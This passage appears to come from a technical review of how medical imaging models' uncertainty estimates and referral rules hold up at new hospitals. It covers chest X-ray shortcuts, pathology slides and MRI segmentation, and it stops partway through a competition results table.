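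The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure is higher because many of the comparisons pair a diseased image from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH, and knowing the hospital is usually enough to tell which is which. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, the network's AUC was 0.815, although that estimate is based on only 39 pneumonia cases.

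Zech and colleagues tested the explanation by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Networks trained with a rate ten times higher at one hospital than at the other did better on new images from those two hospitals than networks trained with equal rates, but not on images from Indiana.

A network that uses the hospital as evidence of pneumonia can make confident errors at a new hospital. The odds of pneumonia were 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, a ratio of about 43. Suppose the signs in a patient's lungs multiply the odds by 10. The network would give this patient an 84% chance of pneumonia if the image resembled one from Mount Sinai, and 11% if it resembled one from NIH. At a third hospital, a feature of the scanner could determine which probability the network gives. If the network refers only images with a probability between 20% and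 80%, it would not refer this image in either case.

COVID-19 models had the same weakness. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. Training on images from a single region did not prevent the loss.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) directly links shortcuts to overconfidence. The researchers trained one network on CheXpert and another on the same images with an artificial cue added to the diseased ones. The second network became overconfident. This overconfidence was already extreme in the earliest layers when the cue was noise spread over the whole image, but developed in later layers when the cue was a small local mark. The cue matched the disease perfectly, which real hospital markers rarely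 do, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

Averaging several networks may not expose a shortcut, because they can all learn the same one, as in Wimmer and colleagues' experiment with a single coloured pixel.

### Errors that may be disagreements about labels

Some apparent confident errors may reflect differences in how image collections define a finding. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, trained networks on four large chest X-ray collections and tested each on the others. They set the best cut-off separately for each test collection so that a misplaced threshold could not explain any failure. An enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs transferred well, while "infiltration", a loosely defined finding, transferred worst. If the images had been the main problem, they argue, performance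 should have dropped for all the findings. They conclude that the collections define some findings differently.

When other groups relabelled NIH images for pneumonia, their F1 agreement with the original labels on positive cases was as low as 10%, where 100% is perfect agreement. Networks trained on different collections could also disagree about individual patients even when each had a good AUC for the finding.

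Part of the difference comes from the source of the labels. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labelled the images from 650 chest X-ray examinations at Cambridge University Hospitals without the patients' histories, and separately labelled the written reports without the images. Switching between the two sets of labels changed the models' measured performance and which model ranked best. A radiologist writing a report knows why the patient came in, and a label taken from the report reflects that knowledge. In CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14, software extracted the labels from reports.

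Labelling disagreements can make referral look worse than it is. Let q be the fraction of counted errors that are really faulty labels, and suppose that these are spread evenly over all confidence levels. Referral then catches them only at the rate r, so

measured c = (1 − q) × (true c) + q × r

If referring 20% of images catches 60% of the real mistakes, and a third of the counted errors are faulty labels, the measured share of errors caught is only 47%. This calculation leaves out cases in which a faulty label happens to match a wrong diagnosis.

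Better labels can make a classifier score higher at a new hospital than on data from its original source. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on ChestX-ray14 and tested it on images from two hospitals in Hanoi, where five radiologists had agreed on each label. Its average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 on ChestX-ray14 to 0.893 on the Hanoi images, which they attribute to the cleaner labels.

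Cohen and colleagues argue against retraining a model on local data because the model may learn only the local labelling habits. Learning those habits could be useful to a hospital that wants results consistent with its own radiologists' practice. The objection matters more if the local labels are wrong about what is in the image.

### Confidence after a move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, measured how confident two networks were in their mistakes after a change of hospital. They trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, another standard image classifier, on 191,027 CheXpert images to detect pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), then tested both networks on about 1,800 MIMIC-CXR images. For each network and finding, they fitted a temperature T on 202 CheXpert images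 and applied it unchanged to MIMIC-CXR.

| Network and finding | AUC, CheXpert → MIMIC-CXR | Fitted T | Mean confidence on wrong predictions, before → after scaling | ECE, before → after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.914 → 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.833 → 0.864 | 0.022 → 0.028 |
| ResNet, effusion | 0.932 → 0.855 | 0.746 | 0.721 → 0.764 | 0.181 → 0.181 |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.935 → 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.791 → 0.819 | 0.049 → 0.046 |
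| DenseNet, effusion | 0.926 → 0.853 | 0.764 | 0.702 → 0.741 | 0.100 → 0.105 |

AUC fell by 7 to 13 points. The CheXpert figures are uncertain and probably optimistic, because they come from the same 202 images that Zhang and colleagues used to choose the best version of each network. If pneumothorax is as common in those images as the 3.5% they report for CheXpert, only about seven show one. DenseNet was slightly better than ResNet for pneumothorax on CheXpert and slightly worse on MIMIC-CXR, but the confidence intervals overlap on both datasets, so the reversal could be chance.

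Temperature scaling hardly changed ECE, but it raised mean confidence on wrong predictions in all four cases. These four rises are not fully independent. The networks were underconfident on the CheXpert images, so every fitted temperature was below 1. Dividing by a number below 1 moves every score away from zero, which raises confidence in every prediction, right or wrong. The result is still useful because it shows that a correction that suited the CheXpert images made the networks more confident in their mistakes on other images.

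Temperature scaling can do harm if staff leave the referral threshold unchanged. Suppose a hospital refers every image with confidence below 0.75. ResNet's temperature for effusion raises a confidence of 0.70 to 0.76, so the hospital no longer refers that image. If staff convert the threshold in the same way, to 0.81, the hospital refers exactly the same images as before.

### Why one temperature cannot repair the ranking

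Temperature scaling does not change the order in which cases are referred in a two-class problem. Suppose one healthy eye scores +3, a confident false alarm, and another scores −1, a correct but hesitant diagnosis. At any temperature, the false alarm is three times as far from zero, so the correct diagnosis is referred first.

Moving the boundary, for example by subtracting 2.5 from both scores, would reverse the order, but choosing the right number requires some knowledge of the new site. Subtracting a constant would not help with a malignant lesion deep inside the benign cluster, because the scores of the benign lesions around it would shift by the same amount.

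Fitting the temperature more carefully can improve calibration at a new hospital, but it does not remove this limit. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including chest X-rays from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For single networks, the most robust approach was to fit the temperature on home images mixed with unrelated photographs of textures, about one for every ten home images. This lowered calibration error at the new site but often raised it at home. For ensembles, the texture photographs often made calibration worse, and applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked best. These methods could keep the meaning of a fixed threshold closer to what was intended at a new hospital.

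### Heatmaps of confident false findings

Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to a prediction, to study pneumothorax findings to which a model gave a probability of at least 0.9. DenseNet had 18 correct findings of this kind, and in 15 of them the heatmap was concentrated on the upper right lung. The heatmaps for its 8 false findings looked the same. ResNet's heatmaps were more spread out, and it had 4 confident false findings.

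Zhang and colleagues propose that many CheXpert patients developed a pneumothorax after a medical procedure, such as the insertion of a catheter into a vein on the right side, so DenseNet may have learned the usual location instead of the signs of the condition. They did not check this against patient records, and a difference between 8 and 4 false findings is too small to show that one network relies on a shortcut more than the other.

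The heatmaps would not have helped a clinician pick out the false findings either, since heatmaps for false and correct findings looked alike. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with 303,768 decisions per model from three sites. For each finding, they measured how much of the heatmap fell on the chest. Adding this measure to a confidence-based error detector fitted at the training hospital improved the detector's AUC by at most 0.011, and for one network it made the detector worse in Hanoi.

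In networks such as DenseNet, which average their features before the final layer, the values of the full heatmap add up to the disease score minus a constant, multiplied by the size of the map. A confident false finding therefore always comes with a strong heatmap, so these maps are unlikely to help catch it.

Plain confidence did better but still missed many false findings. Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet reported 1,160 findings as present on the Hanoi images, of which 56.6% were false. Referring the less confident half lowered the false share among the rest to 42.1%. This caught about 63% of the false findings, compared with 50% for random referral.

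### A second model or a check on the image

A second model can catch a confident error if it has learned different features from the first. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five networks of different designs to monitor a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The monitor needs only the product's answer, so a hospital can use it without access to the product's internal workings.

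The commercial product was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans. At least one of the five networks disagreed with it on 454 of these (77%), and on 848 scans that the product had read correctly. Referring every scan with any disagreement would send 45% of scans to a radiologist and leave an error rate of 8.5% on the rest, compared with 20% on all scans.

On the other 138 errors, all five networks agreed with the product. Most of these scans had extremely subtle bleeding or something that closely resembled bleeding, which suggests that a second model helps least when the image is misleading. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend a looser rule than referring every disagreement, and the right rule depends on how common bleeding is. With bleeding in 5% of patients, their rule for scans that the product called negative raised false alarms on 1.4% of scans for a relative gain in accuracy of only 0.41%.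 These figures also do not isolate the effect of changing hospitals. A monitor should probably be trained on other hospitals' images, since networks trained on the same images may pick up the same site shortcut.

An input check tests whether an image resembles those the model was trained on. Zech and colleagues' networks identified the source hospital almost perfectly, so a program could probably detect that images come from an unfamiliar site. But it would flag nearly all of that site's images, including those the model reads correctly, so the check is more useful for showing that the model needs local testing than for choosing which images to refer.

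Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, propose a check for individual images called CANARY. The softmax score misses changes in an image's features that do not affect the network's confidence. CANARY takes the features that softmax ignores and measures how typical they are for the predicted class. It matched or improved on softmax in 382 of 385 comparisons under shift, with the largest gains on natural shifts, where softmax was weakest. The tests used everyday photographs, so its value on medical images is unknown. TrustScore also relies on features, and Bernhardt and colleagues found that it did poorly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the networks separated the classes less cleanly.

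Such a check works best for the outliers on Bungert and colleagues' map. A malignant lesion deep inside the benign cluster has features typical of benign lesions, so the check would pass it too. Catching that lesion takes a second model that has learned to tell it from benign lesions, or a clinician who reviews some of the images that the first model classified with high confidence.

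## Pathology slides from other hospitals, scanners and stains

For retinopathy images and chest X-rays, a change of site often left the uncertainty ranking little better than chance. The ranking has worsened much less for models that look for cancer in tissue slides, provided the new hospital sends the same kind of tissue with the same kind of cancer.

### What varies between laboratories

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from a thin slice of tissue on a glass slide. The laboratory preserves the tissue, embeds it in wax, cuts a slice a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stains it. The usual stains are haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most other structures pink. A scanner then turns the slide into a digital image that can contain billions of pixels.

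Each of these steps differs between hospitals. A thicker slice takes up more stain and looks darker. Staining times and recipes change the balance of blue and pink, and scanners from different manufacturers reproduce colour and sharpness differently. Castro and colleagues call these differences acquisition shifts. The tissue itself may also differ, as when a hospital sends samples from another organ or with a rarer type of cancer.

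Developers commonly handle differences in colour in two ways. Colour augmentation randomly changes the brightness, contrast and hue of each training image so that the network learns to ignore such changes. Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of every slide to match a reference before the network processes it.

### From tiles to a slide

A whole slide is too large for an ordinary network, so software cuts it into hundreds or thousands of small squares called tiles. The network scores each tile, and a second step combines the scores into one answer for the slide. Most studies of uncertainty in pathology measure it only for individual tiles, even though pathologists receive whole slides.

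The second step matters because a slide can contain very little tumour. Suppose a slide has 2,000 tiles, of which five contain a small metastasis (cancer that has spread from elsewhere). The network gives those five a tumour probability of 0.95 and every other tile 0.01. The average is 0.012, almost the same as the 0.010 of a healthy slide, so averaging would miss the metastasis. Calling a slide positive if any tile is positive would instead flag healthy slides. If the network wrongly calls 1% of healthy tiles positive, a healthy slide of this size would have about 20 false positives.

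Combining the tiles' uncertainties raises the same problem. Five doubtful tiles among 2,000 hardly change the slide's average uncertainty, while a rule that refers any slide with a doubtful tile would refer nearly every slide. Many newer systems also learn how to combine the tiles. They give each tile an attention weight and classify the weighted sum of the tiles' features, so a few suspicious tiles can decide the result.

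### Finding wrong tiles at a new hospital

Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020), in *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, trained networks to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The training slides came from six hospitals, two of which also supplied the internal test slides. A seventh hospital supplied the external test slides. An eighth supplied slides of lymph nodes containing colon cancer, which is an adenocarcinoma like the breast cancers in training but starts in a different organ.

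The study compared a plain ResNet-50, a deep ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes, and mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. It scored each method by its AUC for detecting errors, which is the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified tile has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correctly classified one. The deep ensemble's AUC was 83.9% at the internal hospitals, 82.3% at the external one and 78.6% on colon cancer.

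In *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test between two countries. They trained five smaller networks on 270 lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals and tested them on 114 slides from a medical centre in Sweden. The AUC for finding tumour fell only from 0.975 to 0.968. They also divided the Swedish tumour tiles into ductal carcinoma, which makes up about 70% of breast cancers, and lobular carcinoma, which makes up about 10% and is harder for pathologists to see.

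Neither study reports the share of errors caught at a given referral rate, but it can be estimated. If the uncertainty scores of right and wrong tiles follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC gives d, and d and the error rate together give the share of errors among the most uncertain 20% of tiles. The table applies this to the deep ensembles. The last two columns are approximate, because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly.

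| Study and test tiles | Error rate, all tiles | AUC for detecting errors | Estimated share of errors caught at 20% referral | Estimated retained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thagaard: internal hospitals | 9.9% | 83.9 | 64% | 4.4% |
| Thagaard: external hospital | 5.7% | 82.3 | 64% | 2.5% |
| Thagaard: colon cancer | 21.9% | 78.6 | 48% | 14% |
| Pocevičiūtė: Netherlands | 8.6% | 81.8 | 62% | 4.1% |
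| Pocevičiūtė: Sweden, all | 8.2% | 79.1 | 57% | 4.4% |
| Pocevičiūtė: Sweden, ductal | 6.1% | 84.2 | 68% | 2.5% |
| Pocevičiūtė: Sweden, lobular | 17.7% | 67.8 | 37% | 14% |

Performance dropped very little at the new hospital in either study. At the same referral rate, Monte Carlo dropout caught an estimated 60% or so of its errors at the external hospital in Thagaard and colleagues' study, compared with about 24% in India in Jain and colleagues' retinopathy study.

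Colon and lobular cancer, by contrast, both raised the error rate and weakened the uncertainty ranking, so about one in seven retained tiles would still be wrong.

The abstract of the Swedish study says that uncertainty detected between 70% and 90% of the model's errors, which suggests better performance than the table does. The paper does not count detected errors, but the range matches its AUCs for detecting errors, which run from about 0.70 to 0.89 depending on the hospital and the cut-off for calling a tile tumour. An AUC of 0.8 doesn't mean that referral catches 80% of errors. Catching 80% of errors on the Swedish tiles would mean referring about 42% of them, under the same bell-curve assumption.

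The paper also reports two AUCs for finding lobular tumour, 0.889 in the text and 0.899 in two tables. 0.899 is probably correct because it appears twice, and the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

A higher AUC for detecting errors can also reflect a worse classifier. On the Dutch tiles, raising the cut-off for calling a tile tumour from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the ensemble's AUC for errors from 0.751 to 0.891 but lowered its accuracy from 93.5% to 87.5%. By the same estimate, the retained error at 20% referral is about 4% in both cases, because the extra errors were easy to catch.

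### Which uncertainty score to use

Thagaard and colleagues found deep ensembles the most reliable. At the external hospital, the ensemble's calibration error (ECE) was 0.006, compared with 0.021 for the plain network and 0.026 for Monte Carlo dropout. On colon cancer, all the methods became overconfident, and ECE rose to 0.075 for the ensemble and 0.133 for Monte Carlo dropout.

Two studies reached conflicting results on how well Monte Carlo dropout ranks errors. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues copied Thagaard and colleagues' set-up, with a single dropout layer before the output, half of its units switched off and 50 passes. Thagaard and colleagues found that this ranked errors slightly better than the plain network did. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues found that it ranked them far worse, with an AUC of 0.62 on the Swedish tiles compared with 0.78 for a single network without dropout at test time.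 They used a smaller network (ResNet-18), but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap by itself.

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also recommend a new score based on the average prediction s:

u = 1 − 2(s − 0.5)²

On the Swedish tiles, the ensemble had an AUC for errors of 0.791 with this score and 0.766 with predictive entropy, and they conclude that the new score copes better with a change of hospital. But both scores rank tiles by how far s is from 0.5, so their AUCs should be identical, as they are to three decimal places on the Dutch tiles. The difference on the Swedish tiles must come from something other than the formula, perhaps a detail of the calculation, so it is not a reason to prefer either score.

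Their third method, test-time augmentation, may be the most useful to a hospital. The program makes 50 randomly altered copies of each tile, runs the network on each and averages the results. On Swedish tiles, its AUC for detecting errors was 0.788, close to the ensemble's 0.791. The method doesn't require access to the network's internals, so a hospital could apply it to a commercial product that accepts altered images and returns a probability. However, it improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over a single run and took 50 times the computation.

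### Cancers absent from training

Thagaard and colleagues also used lymph nodes containing head and neck squamous cell carcinoma, a type of cancer that was not in the training data. They tested whether uncertainty could distinguish these tumour tiles from the external hospital's ordinary tiles. The AUC was 73.2 for the deep ensemble, 64.1 for the plain network and 59.8 for Monte Carlo dropout. To flag 95% of the squamous tiles, the ensemble would also have had to flag 93% of the ordinary ones.

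Mixup did much better, with an AUC of 86.3, but it was the worst method at detecting errors on colon cancer. Similarly, the radial ensemble in the retinopathy benchmark detected severe disease but ranked its own mistakes poorly.

The low uncertainty did limited harm in this test, because the ensemble classified 89.7% of the tiles correctly. A model that only has to detect cancer in a lymph node can be right about a type absent from its training data, such as a squamous metastasis. Low uncertainty becomes dangerous when the model also has to name the type of cancer, or when the new abnormality is not a tumour. Thagaard and colleagues concluded that such models were ready for use on the organ and disease they were trained for, but that hospitals should not expect them to flag new abnormalities.

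### Good averages and bad slides

Pooling all the tiles from a hospital can hide failures on particular slides. Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift*, used Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals. Fifty of the slides have tumour outlines. In the harder of two tests, the researchers trained on three hospitals with 3DHistech scanners and tested on the other two, one with a Philips scanner and one with a Hamamatsu.

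They pooled all tiles from a group of hospitals and measured referral by the balanced accuracy on retained tiles, averaged over all referral rates. They also calculated each slide's balanced accuracy without referral and took the median. The table gives both measures for the harder test, in percent.

| Method | Pooled tiles, averaged over referral rates: home → new | Median slide, no referral: home → new |
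|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 90.6 → 94.0 | 80.2 → 74.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.8 → 96.4 | 81.3 → 79.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.6 → 96.1 | 79.5 → 73.5 |
| Variational inference | 89.5 → 96.4 | 79.1 → 69.6 |
| Ensemble with variational inference | 89.6 → 97.4 | 81.3 → 74.9 |

Every method did better on the new scanners than on those used in training by the pooled measure, but worse on the median slide. Mehrtens and colleagues explain that one of the new hospitals contributed slides with an unusually large amount of tumour. Many tiles from those slides consist entirely of tumour, and the networks are most confident and accurate on such tiles.

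Suppose one slide has 2,000 tumour tiles and the network finds 1,960, while another has 20 and the network finds 8. The pooled detection rate is 97%, but the network missed 12 of the 20 tumour tiles on the second slide. The studies by Thagaard, Pocevičiūtė and their colleagues also pooled tiles across slides, so their results may look better than the results on a typical slide.

In the easier test, the new hospitals used a make of scanner that was already in the training data. The plain network's balanced accuracy on the median slide still fell from 85.5% to 69.6%.

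On the pooled tiles, accuracy rose steadily with the referral rate for every method except test-time augmentation, and most of the gain came from the first 20% of tiles referred. Mehrtens and colleagues also left out each hospital in turn and ranked the eight methods on it. The single plain network came first at two of the five hospitals. The ensemble with variational inference, the best in the table above, came first at one hospital and last at another. Choosing a method based on one outside hospital is therefore unreliable here too.

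The most uncertain tiles often lay at the edges of tumours, where tiles contain both healthy and cancerous tissue and the outlines are least exact. Referring these tiles raises accuracy on the rest but may not help a pathologist much, because the slide's diagnosis does not depend on the edge of a metastasis if the network has confidently found the middle.

### Referring whole slides

Mehrtens and colleagues trained a model on colorectal cancer slides to predict microsatellite instability, a genetic feature that affects treatment, and tested it on 60 slides from two other centres. An attention-based method reached an AUC of about 0.72, compared with 0.62 for averaging the most confident 1% of tiles. Referring uncertain slides raised accuracy on the rest, and ensembles did better than single models. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 60 test slides.

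Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of slide referral in a new cohort, in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*. They trained networks on 941 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection, to distinguish adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, the two main types of non-small cell lung cancer.

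Their method works in two stages. For each tile, the program makes 30 passes with Monte Carlo dropout and takes the standard deviation as the tile's uncertainty. It discards tiles above a first threshold, and the average uncertainty of the remaining tiles becomes the slide's uncertainty. If this is above a second threshold, the system gives no answer for the slide. Each threshold maximises

(share of wrong predictions above the threshold) + (share of right predictions below it) − 1

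and the researchers calculated both on held-out parts of the training collection. They point out that earlier pathology studies had chosen thresholds after looking at the uncertainty of the very data they were testing on.

The first stage solves part of the tile problem. The networks had trained only on tumour regions that pathologists had outlined, but the outside slides had no outlines, so the program also had to process healthy lung and connective tissue. Many of the tiles with high uncertainty contained little or no tumour.

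On an outside collection of 416 patients from several institutions, accuracy was 85.3% without referral and 97.5% on the cases the system kept. On 186 patients from the Mayo Clinic, it rose from 94.1% to 100%. The system withheld about a quarter of its predictions overall. If it referred a quarter of the 416 patients, it caught about 87% of the errors, compared with the 25% expected from random referral. The 87% figure is approximate because the accuracy without referral comes from a separately trained network.

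The system also helped when lung-trained networks were used on other organs. On 2,456 adenocarcinomas from organs such as the breast, colon and prostate, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 95.2% when only confident predictions were counted, but these covered only 59% of the slides. The system was also run on 4,015 tumours that were neither of the two types the networks could predict. It made no prediction for 78.5% of them, but gave the other 862 a wrong label with high confidence.

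These are the best results for referral at new sites in the studies described so far, but the conditions were favourable. The two types of lung cancer were about equally common in training and usually look different under a microscope. When Dolezal and colleagues made one type ten times rarer in the training data, the retained predictions were no better than those of a network that did not estimate uncertainty. The largest of these experiments had only 26 slides of the rarer type, so either the imbalance or the small number of examples could be the cause.

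### Methods from 2026

Three more recent approaches change how a model expresses uncertainty about unfamiliar slides. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* trains the members of an ensemble on different subsets of the data, so that their disagreement reflects more than their random starting points. In each training step, one network learns from the whole batch of images, and each of the others learns only from the images it currently finds hardest. With five networks and the default setting, they learn from 100%, 87.5%, 75%, 62.5% and 50% of the batch. The hard images represent cases that might be more common at another hospital.

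The networks' lowest and highest probabilities then form an interval, and the uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy within it. If the probabilities of tumour run from 0.6 to 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.673 − 0.325 = 0.348. In the same Camelyon17 test with new scanners, this ensemble had a better referral curve than an ordinary deep ensemble. An older method, which trains each network to output its own interval, was the one whose accuracy on the retained images fell as the referral rate rose.

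Like disagreement, the credal ensemble's score is zero when every network gives exactly 0.5, so the system would retain such a tile.

The second approach uses foundation models, large networks pretrained on millions of unlabelled pathology tiles. Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, combined five of them in a system called DICE. Each foundation model has its own attention-based classifier, and training rewards the five classifiers both for giving the right answer and for agreeing with one another. The researchers prove that, for K classifiers,

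disagreement ≤ (K − 1) / K² × (penalty for not agreeing)

so with five classifiers, disagreement on a slide is at most 0.16 times the penalty. Training for agreement therefore removes some of the signal that ensembles normally provide, and the system ranks slides by total entropy instead. The researchers acknowledge that too much agreement could harm the uncertainty estimates.

They trained on Camelyon16, an earlier dataset from two Dutch hospitals, and tested on Camelyon17. DICE without its extra term for aligning the classifiers' internal features was best at separating correctly classified slides from misclassified ones, ahead of Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble. Its effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.66. This is the chance that a misclassified slide has higher entropy than a correctly classified one minus the chance of the reverse, so it corresponds to an AUC for detecting errors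 of (1 + 0.66) / 2 = 0.83. That is about as good as the 2020 results on tiles, and detecting errors on whole slides is harder and more relevant. However, the two Camelyon16 hospitals are also among the five in Camelyon17, so only part of the test set came from new hospitals.

The third approach replaces the final classifier with a Gaussian process. In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) applied one to features from the foundation model Phikon. They trained it on about 302,000 tiles from three Camelyon17 hospitals, validated it on a fourth and tested it on a fifth. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead of using the usual variational approximation, and first compressed the problem to 200 dimensions to make the computation manageable.

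A Gaussian process bases its prediction for a tile on the tile's similarity to the training tiles, which here is

exp(−distance² / (2 × 54²))

At a distance of 54, roughly the typical distance between two training tiles, the similarity is 0.61. At three times that distance it is 0.01. The training data therefore have almost no influence on the prediction for a tile far from all of them, so its probability moves towards 0.5 and the model refers it. Compared with the baselines, the method reduced calibration error by up to 88% and the rate of missed tumour by up to 90%, with the largest gains on unfamiliar hospitals. However, better calibration may not improve the ranking of errors, and the method fails if Phikon gives an unfamiliar cancer nearly the same features as healthy tissue, a problem called feature collapse.

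### Why a new hospital does less damage here than in retinopathy

Variety in the training data is clearly not enough to explain the small losses. It fits Thagaard and colleagues' results, since their networks learned from six sites and did as well at a seventh. But Pocevičiūtė and colleagues trained on data from only two hospitals, and performance barely fell in Sweden. In Mehrtens and colleagues' experiments, the plain network trained on three makes of scanner lost 16 points of balanced accuracy on the median new slide, while the one trained on a single make lost 6. The test slides differed between these two experiments, so the comparison does not show that variety does harm.

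Colour augmentation may also have helped. During training, Pocevičiūtė and colleagues varied contrast between half and one and a half times its original value, and Mehrtens and colleagues changed brightness by up to 20% and hue by up to 10%. Changes like these make a new scanner's colours resemble variation that the network has already learned to ignore. They also address a problem identified by Izmailov and colleagues, that a Bayesian network learns nothing about image features that never vary in training. However, both studies trained all their networks with augmentation, so their results don't show how much it helped.

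Cleaner labels may account for part of the difference. In the Dutch, Swedish and Danish-led studies, the people outlining tumours could check their outlines against extra slides with an antibody stain that makes cancer cells stand out. Two hospitals that use such a stain are likely to agree on which tiles contain cancer. Retinopathy grades and chest X-ray labels taken from written reports are probably less consistent.

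The best-supported explanation is that the task changes little from one hospital to the next. Breast cancer cells look out of place in a lymph node whichever scanner took the image. The evidence comes from comparisons within a single hospital, where preparation and scanning should be similar. Thagaard and colleagues' colon and squamous slides came from the same hospital, but the ensemble misclassified 22% of the colon tiles and 10% of the squamous ones. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues' lobular and ductal tiles came from the same Swedish centre and were compared with the same healthy tiles, but the error rates were 18% and 6%. Both gaps are larger than any that the move to a new hospital produced in these two studies. To find out whether referral will work on its slides, a hospital should therefore check its mix of organs and cancer types as well as its scanner.

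## MRI segmentation on scanners absent from training

Pathology systems have to combine thousands of tile scores into one answer for a slide, and MRI segmentation poses the same problem on a finer scale. A segmentation model outlines a structure, such as a lesion or an organ, by labelling every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as inside or outside it. Together, the labels form a mask, which doctors can use to measure a tumour, count multiple sclerosis lesions or track the shrinkage of a brain region.

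A brain scan can contain a million voxels, so nobody can check each uncertain one. Clinicians review lesions or whole scans, and the system therefore has to combine voxel uncertainties into a score for each lesion or scan.

A change of scanner affects MRI more than many other kinds of imaging. In *Acquisition-invariant brain MRI segmentation with informative uncertainties*, Borges, Shaw and colleagues (2021) explain that the information in MRI lies in the contrast between tissues. The strength of the signal can vary by orders of magnitude between scanners and settings.

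### Why averages and sums mislead

Suppose a scan has 1,000,000 voxels and the model confidently misses a 100-voxel lesion, giving each lesion voxel a 2% probability of being lesion. Each of these voxels then has an entropy of 0.098, and together they add only 0.00001 to the scan's average entropy. Even if the model were as uncertain as possible about all 100 voxels, they would add only 0.00007.

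A large lesion that the model outlines correctly adds much more to the average entropy. A round lesion of 10,000 voxels has about 2,200 voxels on its surface, where even experts disagree about the edge. If those voxels have an entropy of 0.5, they add 0.0011 to the average, 16 times as much as the small lesion could. Referral by average entropy would therefore tend to select patients with large lesions, whether or not their masks were wrong.

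Averaging over a single lesion avoids this dilution, but it only works if the model has outlined the lesion. Summing over the lesion makes the score depend on lesion size again. For example, a real lesion of 1,000 voxels with an entropy of 0.1 each has a sum of 100, while a false alarm of 50 voxels with an entropy of 0.6 each has a sum of 30. The real lesion gets the higher uncertainty score only because it is bigger.

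Some researchers add up the logarithms of the entropies instead, which reverses the bias. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so every extra voxel lowers the score. A false alarm of 1,000 voxels with an entropy of 0.6 each scores −511, so it looks more certain than a real lesion of 50 voxels with an entropy of 0.1 each, which scores −115.

### Agreement between masks

Another approach is to compare the masks that several networks draw for the same scan. The usual measure is the Dice overlap:

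Dice = 2 × (shared voxels) / (voxels in mask A + voxels in mask B)

The Dice score of two masks is twice the number of voxels they share, divided by the sum of their sizes. Masks of 500 and 400 voxels that share 300 score 600 / 900, or 0.67. Scores range from 0 for masks with no shared voxels to 1 for identical masks. An ensemble of five networks gives ten pairs of masks, and the average Dice over those pairs is the confidence score for the scan. Healthy voxels that every network leaves out do not affect the score. Researchers also use Dice to measure accuracy, by comparing the model's mask with an expert's.

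Agreement between masks can be high even when a small lesion is missed. Suppose two networks agree on 10,000 lesion voxels, but only one of them finds a further lesion of 100 voxels. Their Dice is 0.995, so the scan looks safe. If they had agreed on only 100 voxels instead of 10,000, the same disagreement would give a Dice of 0.67. If both networks miss the lesion, it does not affect the score.

### Accuracy on scanners that the developers had not seen

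White matter hyperintensities are bright patches on brain MRI that become more common with age and are linked to stroke and dementia. *Standardized Assessment of Automatic Segmentation of White Matter Hyperintensities* (Kuijf, Biesbroek and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to outline them automatically. Twenty teams trained programs on 60 scans from three scanners, one each in Utrecht, Singapore and Amsterdam. The organisers ran the programs on 110 hidden scans, 90 from the same three scanners and 20 from two others.

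The organisers ranked the teams on overall performance and separately on how little their results varied between the five scanners. The table shows both ranks for seven of the teams.

| Team | Overall rank | Average Dice | Rank for consistency between scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| sysu_media | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| cian | 2 | 0.78 | 5 |
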